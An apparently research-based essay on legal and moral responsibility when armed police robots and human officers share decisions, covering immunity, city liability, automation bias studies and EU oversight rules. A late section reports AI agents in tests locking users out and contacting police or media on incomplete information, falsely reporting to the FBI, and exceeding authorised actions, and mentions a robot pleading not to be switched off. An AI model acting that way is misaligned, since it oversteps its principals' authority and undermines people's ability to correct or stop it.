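Even if the officer's force was unreasonable, qualified immunity may protect her. In *Zorn v. Linton* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court gave immunity to an officer who had put a protester in a wristlock after a verbal warning, because the lower court had not identified an earlier case in which an officer violated the Constitution by doing the same. The Court explained that a general rule against excessive force is not enough. The precedent must be clear enough that an officer who read it beforehand would know it prohibited her specific conduct. The man's lawyer would look for decisions about officers who used a Taser on someone who threatened nobody, and would have a fair chance of finding one.

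Courts sometimes deny officers immunity in cases over less-lethal weapons. *8th Circuit again denies immunity in police clash* (Brown, 2026) describes a teenager permanently blinded by a chemical-filled projectile in Minneapolis in 2020. The Eighth Circuit denied the officer immunity because the two sides disputed the facts, although a dissenting judge warned that the ruling could make police hesitate. A robot's video might settle such a dispute early, in favour of either side.

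If the man wins, the officer probably won't pay him herself. Joanna Schwartz's *Police Indemnification* (2014) found that governments paid about 99.98% of the money plaintiffs recovered in civil-rights cases against the police officers in the study. The department can still discipline the officer, even if she wins in court, because its own rules may be stricter than the Constitution. A state prosecutor could charge her with assault. A federal prosecutor would have to prove that she wilfully violated the man's rights, which would be hard if she honestly thought the phone was a gun.

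### The officer approved the robot's proposal

Now suppose the robot's display marked the man as armed and prompted the officer for permission to fire, and she pressed the button. She is still the person who used force, so he can sue her as before. But she can argue that a reasonable officer would have believed the display. Sinclair thinks that a robot's operator might properly rely on information from a partner, a dispatcher or a member of the public, and a court could treat information from the robot's software the same way. The more accurate the robot has been, the more reasonable it is to trust it, even when it is wrong. If her mistake was reasonable, she did not violate the Constitution, and his federal claim against the city will usually fail too.

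She also has a better claim to immunity. The man's lawyer would say that she shocked someone who was holding a phone. Her lawyer would describe her act more narrowly, as approving a robot's warning that a man was armed, and would argue that no earlier case had prohibited that. *Zorn* supports using the narrower description.

He could reply that the video was on her screen and that a reasonable officer would have looked at it. The strength of that reply depends on how long she had and whether the display showed her the object or only the word "armed". People tend to follow a machine's output and overlook evidence against it (automation bias), so the court would also have to decide whether a reasonable officer would do the same.

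Adensamer and Klausner (2021), in *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop*, argue that employees should not be accountable for automated decisions they cannot check. They discuss software that helps European police make decisions such as whom to search, and their main concern is discrimination. Officers have to accept or reject the software's suggestions, often faster than they used to decide for themselves, whether or not anyone has trained them to understand it. Adensamer and Klausner conclude that responsibility passes to the software's programmers, its quality controllers and the managers who introduced it. If nobody can tell which of these people is responsible in a particular case, the result is what the paper calls a "responsibility vacuum". They add that shifting responsibility away from individuals is especially worrying in the police, where it is already hard to discipline officers who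 discriminate.

On this view, the officer is to blame if she had ten seconds and a clear picture of the phone, but not if she had one second and saw only the word "armed". So when a department chooses what the screen shows and how long the robot waits, it also decides how far its officers can be held responsible for their approvals. It could require officers to look at the video before approving and discipline those who don't, but only if the robot gives them time.

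### The robot fired and the officer did not stop it

In the last version, the officer used no force, and the man can't sue the robot because it is not a person. He could try to sue the officer for failing to stop the robot. American police have a duty to intervene when a colleague uses unlawful force, and an officer who doesn't can be liable if she knew or had reason to know about it and had a realistic opportunity to prevent it. In *O'Neill v. Krzeminski* (1988), a federal appeals court held that an officer had no such opportunity when a colleague struck a man three times in rapid succession.

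A Taser shock starts as suddenly as a punch, but it normally lasts five seconds, and the robot could repeat it. If the robot gave no warning, the officer could not have prevented the first shock. She might have cut it short, and she would have had a much better chance of preventing a second. But the man's brain injury came from his fall, and he probably fell in the first second. Even if a court found that she acted too slowly, it might decide that she could not have prevented the worst of the harm.

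An officer's duty to intervene may not cover robots, because courts developed it for officers who watch other officers violate the Constitution. A police dog case suggests another argument for holding the officer liable. In *Watkins v. City of Oakland* (1998), a federal appeals court denied immunity to a handler accused of letting his dog bite a suspect for too long. The court treated the length of the bite as a question about the handler's own use of force. Another court could treat a robot the same way if the officer was in charge of it, but an officer who was merely walking beside it is less like a handler.

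The human officer could also claim qualified immunity if she were sued for failing to stop the robot. A captain and a lieutenant in Louisiana obtained it in the Fifth Circuit's *Williams v. Voorhies* (May 2026) against claims of excessive force and failure to intervene, because their alleged actions had not violated clearly established law. The first officer who fails to stop a robot will have an even stronger argument that the law was not clearly established.

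Another difficulty is that the Fourth Amendment covers a "seizure" only if the government meant to stop the person by the means it used. In *Brower v. County of Inyo* (1989), police parked a lorry across a road, and a fleeing driver hit it and died. The Supreme Court treated this as a seizure, even though no officer had touched him, because the police had put the lorry there to stop him. A robot that fires its Taser because its software classified a man as a threat is also doing what the police sent it to do. But if an electrical fault set off the Taser, there may have been no seizure, and the man would have to rely on state law.

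Disciplining the officer is much easier than suing her. A department can require officers to stop a robot's unlawful force, and qualified immunity, which can block a lawsuit against her, does not protect her job. Prosecutors would struggle to show that she wilfully failed to press the stop button when she had only a second or two. A jury convicted the former officers who failed to help George Floyd, but they had minutes to act.

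### Whether the robot's settings are city policy

The man could also sue the city. Since *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), a city has been liable under Section 1983 only if its own policy or custom caused the violation, and employing the officer is not enough. But a city cannot claim qualified immunity. If the robot fired by itself, suing the city may be his best federal claim, although he would have to persuade the court that a city can violate the Constitution when none of its officers did. Some federal appeals courts allow such claims.

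A policy can be a written rule or a single decision by an official with final authority. Suppose the police chief signs an order that robots may fire their Tasers when the probability of an attack is above 0.83, the illustrative threshold calculated earlier for a robot alone. The Supreme Court has not decided whether a software setting can be a policy, but there seems to be little reason for this one to count less than a rule in the officers' handbook. The robot applies its threshold on every call, which makes it more consistent than officers, who forget or reinterpret handbooks.

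Adensamer and Klausner's distinction between "retail" and "wholesale" bias supports this argument. In their example, a caseworker with an unconscious prejudice about eyebrows affects about 3,000 people a year. If the same prejudice were built into software used by 300 caseworkers, it could affect 900,000. One bad threshold in a fleet of robots would likewise affect everyone the robots encountered.

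With the threshold at 0.83, about one in six people in borderline cases would not have been about to attack, and the city would have accepted this error rate in advance. Its lawyers would reply that *Graham* tolerates reasonable mistakes, and that human officers also make them, at an unrecorded rate. The court would have to decide how many predictable mistakes are reasonable, a question that doesn't arise when it judges a single decision by one officer.

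The claim is weaker if nobody at the city chose the threshold. The department may have kept the manufacturer's default, an update may have changed it, or the robot may have learned from its training data to treat dark objects as guns without anyone deciding that it should. The man would then probably have to show that the city was deliberately indifferent to the danger, the standard that the Supreme Court applies when a city fails to train its officers. Evidence that the department had ignored earlier false alarms would help him, but after a first accident he would have little such evidence. This gives departments a reason to learn as little as possible about their robots. Legislators could change that by requiring a named official to approve every setting and update.

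Stanley (2016), in *The Use of Killer Robots By Police*, suggests another argument against the department. He notes that a weapon may be unconstitutional if it is so unreliable that it is likely to cause collateral damage, and that police robots can suffer from degraded signals and hacking. If the department knew its robot often mistook phones for guns, arming it might be unreasonable whatever the officer did in the hallway.

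The table compares the three versions under American law. It includes the manufacturer, which would face ordinary claims over defective products.

| | The officer ordered it | The officer approved it | The robot fired by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suing the officer | Possible, subject to immunity | Possible, but trusting the robot may have been reasonable | Only if she had a realistic chance to stop it, and perhaps not even then |
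| Disciplining her | Possible if she broke department rules | Possible if she approved without checking | Possible, even if she had little time |
| Prosecuting her | Possible, but hard if she made an honest mistake | Harder still | Very unlikely to succeed |
| Suing the city | Only if a policy or custom caused the shock | Stronger if it told officers to trust the robot | Strongest if a city official chose the settings |
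| Suing the manufacturer | Unlikely to succeed unless the equipment failed | Possible if defective software caused the false warning | Possible if defective software caused the shock |

### From responsibility gap to crumple zone

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 article about machines that learn. He thought it unjust to hold people responsible for a machine's actions if they could not have had enough control over it, according to *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind* (Walker-Munro and Assaad, 2022), a study of military teams of people and machines.

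Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, applied the problem to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). The programmers of such a weapon can't predict all its choices, and they may have warned the army that it would sometimes attack the wrong target. The commander who sends it into battle doesn't control which target it picks. Punishing the weapon itself doesn't make sense either. Sparrow believed that killing in war is permissible only if someone can be held responsible for it, so he concluded that using these weapons would be unethical.

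His argument is less convincing about whether a police department should pay compensation. The chief could not have predicted that the robot would shock this man, but could have predicted that it would eventually shock someone wrongly, and deployed it anyway. A scholar whom Sinclair quotes argues similarly about war that those who decide to use fully autonomous robots should remain accountable to innocent victims, however good the programming was. This seems enough to make a department pay, but it would not be enough to send the chief to prison, so the gap is mainly a problem for punishment.

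A human partner may not close the gap, even though she was at the scene and could have stopped the robot. She may instead become a moral crumple zone, which protects a technological system at the expense of its human operator. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish developed the idea in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) and named it after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

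The officer could be blamed for the robot's shock even if everyone tells the truth. The department reports that the robot had a human on the loop. The manufacturer points out that its manual requires an officer to supervise the robot at all times. The log shows that a warning light came on 0.8 seconds before the shock and that she did not press the button. If the robot had been alone, people would have asked why the department deployed it. Because the officer was there, the department can suspend her and leave the robot's settings unchanged.

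In 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but also that Uber had not designed its software to allow for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk and had supervised its drivers poorly.

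Sometimes the blame falls on the victim. Walker-Munro and Assaad describe two cases. In 1981 a robotic arm knocked Kenji Urada, a Japanese worker, into another machine, killing him. In 2022 a chess-playing robot broke a seven-year-old's finger. In both cases people blamed the victim for breaking safety rules, and nobody faced charges. The response could be the same for the man in the hallway if he had ignored the robot's order to drop the phone.

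One way to tell whether a human partner is a real check on the robot is to imagine a different competent officer in her place, with the same screen and the same 0.8 seconds. If that officer could not have stopped the robot either, blaming the partner makes no sense. If most officers would have stopped it, she was negligent, and the machine's involvement should not excuse her.

### Whom people blame

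Juries may not draw this distinction. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated counterparts when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. One driver had primary control and the other could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less than the human.

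In the last version of the hallway case, the robot misread the phone and the officer did not stop it, so both appear to have made a mistake. If jurors think as these participants did, they will be too lenient towards the robot, and therefore towards the people who built and configured it. Awad and colleagues feared that the same leniency would keep juries from regulating shared-control cars properly, and suggested that national laws might be needed.

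*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two experiments on bail decisions, each with 200 people. Participants blamed an AI system and a human about equally for the same decision, but they assigned the human more of some other kinds of responsibility, including responsibility for what should happen in future. They also expected both to justify their decisions, which a human officer could do better than most robots.

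Neither study involved an armed robot, and jurors may treat a police officer differently from a motorist. They may sympathise with her because her job is dangerous, or hold her to a higher standard because of her training. The car study is still the better guide to a joint patrol, because its participants had to divide blame between a human and a machine that had both failed.

### Making the department or the manufacturer pay

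Under Sinclair's fifth rule, which makes the department strictly liable, the injured man would have to show that the robot used force "inappropriately" but not that anyone was at fault. He would sue the department first, and the department could then bring the manufacturer into the case. Sinclair expects the rule to encourage departments to make sure their robots are properly programmed and to write careful procedures. He also expects it to deter smaller departments from buying such robots, which he regards as a useful check on the militarisation of the police. The rule covers only civil liability and leaves criminal law as it is.

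The rule would also protect the human partner. A department that must pay either way gains much less by blaming her for not pressing the button. It may still discipline her to satisfy the public, but it could no longer use her mistake as a defence in court.

However, the rule applies only to fully autonomous robots, because Sinclair thinks existing law works well enough when a human decides to use force. A department could therefore avoid strict liability by adding an approval button, even if its officers had only half a second to press it and always did. As in the version where the officer approved the shock, she could then tell the man that she had reasonably trusted the robot. Legislators could prevent this by extending strict liability to any shock that a robot proposed, unless the officer had enough time and information to reject it.

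Courts could also take "inappropriately" to mean "unreasonably, given what the robot's sensors showed", and the department could then escape liability whenever the phone looked enough like a gun. Strict liability would help the man only if courts judged the shock by what he was really holding and doing. Because the rule requires death or serious injury, it would not cover a man who was wrongly shocked but recovered within the hour, which would probably happen much more often.

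He could also sue the manufacturer under state product-liability law if the robot's design was defective or the company failed to warn of a known danger. He would not have to prove a constitutional violation, and the company could not claim qualified immunity. But one wrong decision does not prove that software is defective. He would need test results and perhaps source code, which the company may regard as trade secrets. The company could also argue that the officer's poor supervision caused the injury.

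There is a good case for making the department liable first. It chose the robot, holds the logs and can require access to the software in the contract, so it is better placed than an injured person to argue with the manufacturer. Taxpayers would bear the cost unless the manufacturer reimbursed the department, but they already pay for most misconduct by human officers.

In *Hands up, Don't Shoot!*, Asaro (2016) calls on human-robot interaction researchers to adopt a moratorium on designing robots that use violent force, which would avoid these disputes. He thinks a machine might learn to recognise a gesture such as raised hands, but that much of the law on police force would be far harder to program. Under a moratorium, the man in the hallway would face an officer holding the Taser herself. She would be easier to sue, but she would also be in more danger and might fire sooner.

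### Human oversight in European law

The American rules described here mostly apply after someone has been hurt. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act instead requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limitations, remain aware of automation bias, disregard its output and interrupt it, for example with a stop button. Sinclair only suggests an interrupt function, whereas Article 14 would require one. But the Act's list of high-risk police uses, which includes evaluating evidence and predicting reoffending, does not mention decisions to use force. Software that decides whether a man is about to attack might therefore fall outside Article 14 unless another part of the Act covered it.

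Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. If the robot had identified the man as a wanted gunman from his face, two officers would each have had to confirm the match before anyone acted on it.

However, the two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This safeguard could therefore be missing from police work in which a false match might lead to force. The exception is not limited to emergencies, though there is a practical case for one when someone's life is in immediate danger.

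The requirements are also not yet in force. The EU postponed them in July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Article 14 will apply to the listed high-risk uses, including biometric identification, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

An older EU law, the Police Directive of 2016, restricts decisions that police software makes alone using personal data. Adensamer and Klausner interpret it to mean that software cannot decide by itself to search someone or check their identity, and that the human involved must understand the automated decision well enough to control it. A shock is more serious than a search, so the same reasoning would count against a robot that fired by itself. But the minimum safeguard in the directive is a right to obtain human intervention, which is of little use to someone the robot has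 already injured.

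## Laboratory experiments on people and machines checking each other

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms of automation bias, or relying too much on a machine. In an error of commission, a person acts on the machine's wrong advice. For example, an officer might approve a shock because the robot's display wrongly marks a man as armed. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. An officer might overlook a knife, for example, because the robot didn't detect it.

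People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, when they reject a machine's advice that is better than their own judgement. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, did not believe it. A good human partner has to avoid both mistakes, and experiments give some idea of how often people do.

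### Following a machine that is wrong

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, asked 26 people to follow a robot to a meeting room. For half of them, the robot performed badly on the way. According to Georgia Tech's own account, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a hidden researcher steered it into the wrong room and drove it round in circles. While the participants were in the meeting room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the participants opened the door, they saw the robot pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. All 26 followed it, although they had come in through a different door marked with exit signs.

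The researchers then tried smaller variations. Some people followed the robot even after an experimenter had told them it was broken. When the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most people still didn't leave the way they had come in. People questioned the robot only when it made mistakes during the emergency.

The participants may have had innocent reasons for following the robot. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists several that the researchers considered, including that participants guessed the fire was fake, were being polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to finish the experiment. The robot was also guiding them, whereas a police officer is supposed to supervise her robot. But in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people stopped trusting a robot that had made mistakes. If urgency makes people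 forget a robot's record, a department can't rely on an officer to remember last week's false alarm during a confrontation.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a task closer to deciding whether someone is a threat. About 9,000 adults in nine countries had seven or ten seconds to judge whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or to an enemy. They then received advice, randomly right or wrong, that the experimenters attributed to either a human analyst or an AI. Participants changed their answer 23% of the time.

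Knowing a little about AI seemed to make people more suggestible. The predicted rate of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with some, and 16% for those with the most. These differences are modest, and switching was sometimes right. Still, they are a reason to doubt that a half-day course on the department's new robot would make officers more sceptical of it.

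Soldiers in training did better at the same task. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. When the AI was wrong about one of the easier images, where a careful person could work out the answer, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of adopting its answer, compared with 18.2% for the public. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

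Whether training made the difference is less clear. West Point selected these cadets before training them, and the two surveys took place three years apart. The study also measured only errors of commission, whereas an officer who is meant to interrupt an autonomous robot will usually fail by doing nothing.

None of this is unique to machines. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reproduces results from a 2022 experiment in which people received identical advice labelled as coming from a human or an AI, and changed their beliefs by similar amounts. The cadets also treated the two kinds of adviser similarly. An officer whose colleague shouts "gun" may be misled as easily as one whose robot displays the word. If so, replacing a human partner with a robot would neither worsen deference nor eliminate it.

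### When the two disagree

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets containing over 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and predicting whether someone would be rearrested. People usually stuck with their first answer when the AI disagreed, even when the AI was right. They kept a correct answer 80% of the time, but switched from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one only 34% of the time.

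This result is encouraging because the human partner's main task is to reject the robot's mistakes. But it applies to people who had already formed their own answer. If the word "armed" appears before the officer has had a proper look at the man, she has no answer of her own to stick to.

Results on harder cases are less reassuring. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. The AI got 76 of them wrong, and people who saw its output adopted its wrong answers more often than not. A police robot might reasonably refer such cases to its human partner so that a person decides when the software is unsure. But if it also shows its best guess, it may bias the officer's judgement.

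A recommendation can also change which mistakes people make without changing how many. In the experiments in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), participants who saw recommendations became more willing to accept, while those who saw none kept a stricter standard of evidence. Both groups performed equally well overall. A police department could therefore find that officers with robots made no more errors than before, but miss that more of those errors were unnecessary shocks and fewer were attacks that nobody stopped.

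### Policies that require human oversight

Governments often require a human overseer without checking whether people can do the job. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by a machine, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

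Green argues that most research contradicts the assumption behind these policies. People are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong, so they follow bad advice and override good advice. He cites London police using live facial recognition, who judged its matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. Similar misplaced trust has led to mistaken arrests elsewhere. He also thinks the policies do harm by reassuring the public about flawed systems and by shifting blame from the officials who bought a system to the employees who operate it.

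Green's argument is a problem for Sinclair, who wanted robots to have human partners partly because the technology was immature. Green would say that if officials don't trust an algorithm to work without frequent human corrections, they should improve it or stop using it.

However, some of Green's evidence applies less to a stop button than to human discretion in general. He reports that American judges often jailed defendants whom an algorithm had recommended releasing. An officer who can only interrupt force can't make the robot harsher in this way, but she can still be unfair in deciding when to stop it. Green cites evidence that judges often treated Black defendants more severely than white defendants with the same risk score, and an officer with the same prejudice could be slower to stop the robot when it used force on a Black person.

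People oversee machines better in some settings than in others. In one trial described in *Man and machine* (2026), judges followed an algorithm's recommendations 70% of the time, and in another study some judges outperformed the algorithm. Adensamer and Klausner, who are generally critical of automation in policing, mention child-welfare hotline staff who noticed an algorithm's errors and responded appropriately. Hotline workers usually have more time to think than an officer standing next to a robot with its Taser raised.

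### Training, explanations and delay

Supporters of human oversight reply that better training and design would help. Their best evidence is the cadets, whose error rate was less than half the public's. Even so, about one in twelve cadets followed wrong advice that they could have checked, although they were in no danger. Green also cites research in which automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output.

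Green cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust an algorithm more, even when it was wrong. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five studies, with 731 participants in all, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than working out the answer alone. An officer can check a robot's report at a glance if the robot circles and enlarges the object in the man's hand. But if it reports only "movement consistent with drawing a weapon", she has to judge the movement all over again, so she may just accept the report.

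A third idea is to make people think before they see the advice, by delaying it or requiring them to answer first. *AI Watchdog* reports that when people make a single decision, this reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do. But three such methods failed among 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients would be violent, which is similar to the judgment the officer in the hallway has to make.

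Berger and colleagues went further by having the human and the AI decide separately. If they disagreed, a second person who had not seen the AI's answer broke the tie. This method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, and it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. On a joint patrol, the remote operator could break ties, provided the operator had not seen the robot's conclusion.

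The method is less suitable for decisions about using force than its overall accuracy suggests. When the AI was wrong, the method did about 12 percentage points worse than ordinary advice, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. It came out ahead overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. A department that cared most about preventing wrongful shocks could let the robot fire only if it and the officer had independently concluded that a shock was justified. This would also block some justified shocks and take time.

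People may start doing this sort of independent checking anyway. In the workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), participants asked to oversee an AI that graded students' tests mostly started grading the tests themselves and comparing the results. This is a thorough way to find mistakes, but it saves no labour, and a police officer can do it only when there is time to assess the situation separately.

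### How many mistakes a partner would catch

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose robots propose 1,000 uses of force and 50 of them are wrong. The table shows how many of those 50 would go ahead with different human partners.

| The partner | Wrong proposals she stops | Wrong proposals that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive: catches 80% | 40 | 10 |
| Deferential: catches 30% | 15 | 35 |
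| Attentive, but relies on the robot's camera | 19 | 31 |
| Attentive, but has enough time in only 40% of cases | 16 | 34 |

A department would struggle to use its own statistics to tell the first two partners apart. If neither ever stopped a justified use of force, the attentive partner would approve 96% of the robot's proposals and the deferential one 98.5%. Somebody would have to review the incidents to know which partner was doing her job.

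A more accurate robot may also make its human partner less vigilant. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found more automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a new robot makes only ten wrong proposals in 1,000, and the attentive partner relaxes until she catches only 30% of them. Seven wrongful uses of force would go ahead, down from ten with the old robot. The public would be slightly safer, but nearly all of the safety would come from the robot, and the partner would prevent only three mistakes, down from 40.

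The third row assumes that 30 of the 50 mistakes come from a misleading camera image, and that the partner catches only 10% of those because she is looking at the same image. She still catches 80% of the other 20. Walker-Munro and Assaad imagine a military version of this problem, in which a pilot attacks a convoy of refugees because the drones accompanying his aircraft have classified it as a legitimate target. The pilot could have refused to fire, but he had no reason to if everything he knew about the convoy came from the drones. Walker-Munro and Assaad conclude that having a human in the loop is "no safeguard against failure".

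Giving the officer her own view of the scene would help, but perhaps less than one might hope. In the data that Berger and colleagues analysed, when one person disagreed with a wrong AI, a second person judging independently rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. People often made the same mistakes as the software. In police work, a phone held out in a dark hallway could look like a gun to both the camera and the officer.

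The last row of the table is about time. For a veto to work, the officer has to notice the warning, judge whether the robot is right and press the button before it fires:

time to notice + time to judge + time to press < length of the warning

If these take her 0.5, 1.0 and 0.3 seconds, she needs more than 1.8 seconds. With a 0.8-second warning she fails every time, however well the department has trained her. A two-second warning would be enough in good conditions, but not if she was looking at the man's wife when it began. Horowitz and Kahn gave their participants at least seven seconds to identify an aircraft, with nothing else to attend to, and many still got it wrong.

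If the robot needs the officer's approval to shock someone, it does nothing when time runs out, instead of going ahead. Requiring approval may also make her feel more responsible for the decision. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. An officer who fails to stop a wrongful shock may therefore find it easier to excuse herself than one who pressed a button to permit it, which is another reason to require approval.

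### Whether an officer would listen to a robot

A robot could also check an officer, for example by telling the officer to stop hitting a man in handcuffs. Researchers have mostly studied whether members of the public obey robots in much milder situations. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (McClurg and Wagner, 2025) reviews these experiments. In one, people doing a tedious computer task protested more when a robot ran the experiment than when a person did. In another, participants were less likely to comply with a robot's punishments, and some may not have accepted that it had any authority to punish them.

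This seems to conflict with the finding that people followed a robot through smoke, but as far as those people knew, they lost nothing by obeying it. An officer who obeys a rebuke has to stop doing what she thinks is necessary and admit, in front of a suspect, that she was wrong. If officers were as stubborn as the participants in Berger and colleagues' study, an officer who wrongly believed that the man was still resisting would reject the robot's correct objection about two times in three. The pair could then fail both when the robot proposes force, because the officer defers to it, and when it objects, because she ignores it.

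How the robot speaks may affect whether people comply, but the findings don't suggest one obvious design. McClurg and Wagner cite studies in which people complied more with coercive language than with offers of a reward, and more with emotional language than with logical argument. In one experiment, people were more willing to obey a robot security guard if it seemed human-like, but in several others the robot's appearance made no difference.

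Giving the robot authority looks like a more promising way to influence officers. In a 2023 experiment, each participant worked with a human and a robot, and whichever had authority influenced the participant more. A police department could apply this finding by ordering officers to step back whenever the robot warned them, unless they stated a reason aloud for the recording. The robot would then be passing on the department's order, and an officer who ignored it without stating a reason would be disobeying her superiors.

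Robots can also influence people by pleading. In a 2018 experiment by Horstmann and colleagues, 43 of the participants heard a small robot object when they were about to switch it off, and 13 of them left it on. A robot that begged an officer to stop might likewise make her hesitate. But its pleading could also discourage her from pressing the stop button when the robot was making the mistake, so a department would be wise not to let its robots argue about being interrupted.

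### A robot that gets in the way

A robot that can obstruct people does not need to persuade them. McClurg and Wagner tested this with 150 male university students and staff, who each played a school shooter in a virtual copy of Columbine High School. Each had five minutes to shoot as many simulated people as possible. In most versions of the experiment, two robots, one on each floor, tried to hinder the shooter without using a weapon.

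Without robots, the participants shot 35 people on average. They shot 19, or 46.6% fewer, when a robot raced to where it predicted the shooter would go and used a siren, flashing lights and smoke. Smoke seems to account for most of the reduction. When the same robot used only lights and a siren, the participants shot 29 people, and when it used none of these distractions, they shot 32. They shot 25 when a robot stayed five metres behind the shooter but released smoke.

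The simulation favored the robots by giving them perfect sensors and no mechanical faults. The participants were also role-playing, although the researchers cite earlier work in which role-players fired about as many shots as real school shooters, with similar accuracy. The result suggests that obstruction can work on someone who does not intend to obey.

It would be much harder to use against an officer. Smoke in a hallway would ruin the robot's video and hide the man's hands from her, which might frighten her into shooting. A robot could instead roll between her and the man on the floor without grabbing her. But the officer, unlike the shooter, may have a stop button. If it disables the whole robot, she can end the robot's check on her at any time. If it doesn't, she may be unable to stop a robot that has misclassified a lawful arrest as an assault. Designers could reduce this conflict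 by making the button disable the robot's weapons and movement but never its camera or transmitter. The robot could then still report her, though it could no longer restrain her.

### Software that reports people

In tests, some AI systems have reported people without being told to. These were language models acting as agents, able to send emails and run commands. In 2025 Anthropic described tests in which its model Claude Opus 4 found evidence of serious wrongdoing by its user. When the model had the necessary tools and had been told to act boldly, it often locked the user out of computer systems or emailed the media and the police. Anthropic warned that the model might do this on the basis of incomplete or misleading information.

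*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025) found that some models reported misconduct far more often than others. Agents reported more often when their instructions encouraged them to act morally, and less often when their tasks were more complex. Whoever writes a police robot's instructions could therefore make it much more or less likely to report an officer, perhaps without anyone outside the department noticing.

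False reports have happened too. Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) had language models run a simulated vending-machine business. One model wrongly concluded that the business had closed, treated a continuing daily fee of two dollars as a crime and tried to report it to the FBI. In 2026 leading AI agents also exceeded what their developers had authorised, so a department could not assume that a robot with the power to report or restrain officers would use it only as intended.

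Even an accurate robot could produce mostly false reports. Adensamer and Klausner explain why with the example of fingerprint matching, where a system that is wrong once in a thousand comparisons yields about 1,000 false matches in a database of a million. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that officers use unlawful force in 20 of 1,000 arrests, and that a robot detects 90% of these cases but wrongly reports 5% of lawful arrests. It would make 18 correct reports and 49 false ones. Officers would soon learn that most of its reports were false, and their supervisors might stop reading them.

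The 18 cases would still be worth finding. An investigator could watch 67 recordings much more easily than 1,000, so the robot would be useful for choosing which arrests to review. Its judgments would be a poor basis for automatic discipline, and a worse one for physically restraining an officer.

### Fear, rank, loyalty and routine

The people in these experiments had little to fear. A frightened officer might defer to the robot more, as people in the smoke apparently did, or she might react to the man before looking at the display. Those would be opposite failures, and a department would need a different remedy for each.

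Most participants also had no superior watching and no friend to protect. In a police pair, the remote operator may be a lieutenant and the partner a recruit a month into the job. She may be reluctant to stop a shock he has approved because he outranks her, or because he knew her father. Kahn and colleagues suggest team experiments to study how orders affect people's reliance on AI. These would help researchers learn about the effect of rank, but not much about the effect of loyalty.

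The experiments were also short. The cadets judged ten aircraft in a survey that took about 12 minutes, whereas an officer might work with the same robot for years. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* found that people who saw recommendations changed their standard of evidence as the experiment went on, while people who saw none did not. Adensamer and Klausner cite a study of British police in which officers' expectations and boredom affected how well they used facial recognition. Months of correct warnings could plausibly reduce an officer's vigilance much more than an afternoon in a laboratory would.

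Departments could test some of this themselves. Airports insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. Similarly, a police department could stage false alarms during training shifts and count how many officers stopped the robot. Repeating the drill over a year would show whether officers were getting worse at this, and putting a senior officer at the remote controls would show how much rank affected their decisions. But the drills wouldn't reproduce the fear officers feel when a Taser is loaded, or the need to protect someone when a colleague really hits a suspect.

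## What body cameras and human partners show

A body camera is the closest thing police already have to a robot witness, and a second officer in the patrol car is the closest thing to a robot partner that could step in. Body cameras have allowed researchers to study officers who know that someone may later watch what they did, in encounters with real suspects where the officers' careers are at stake.

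### The camera trials

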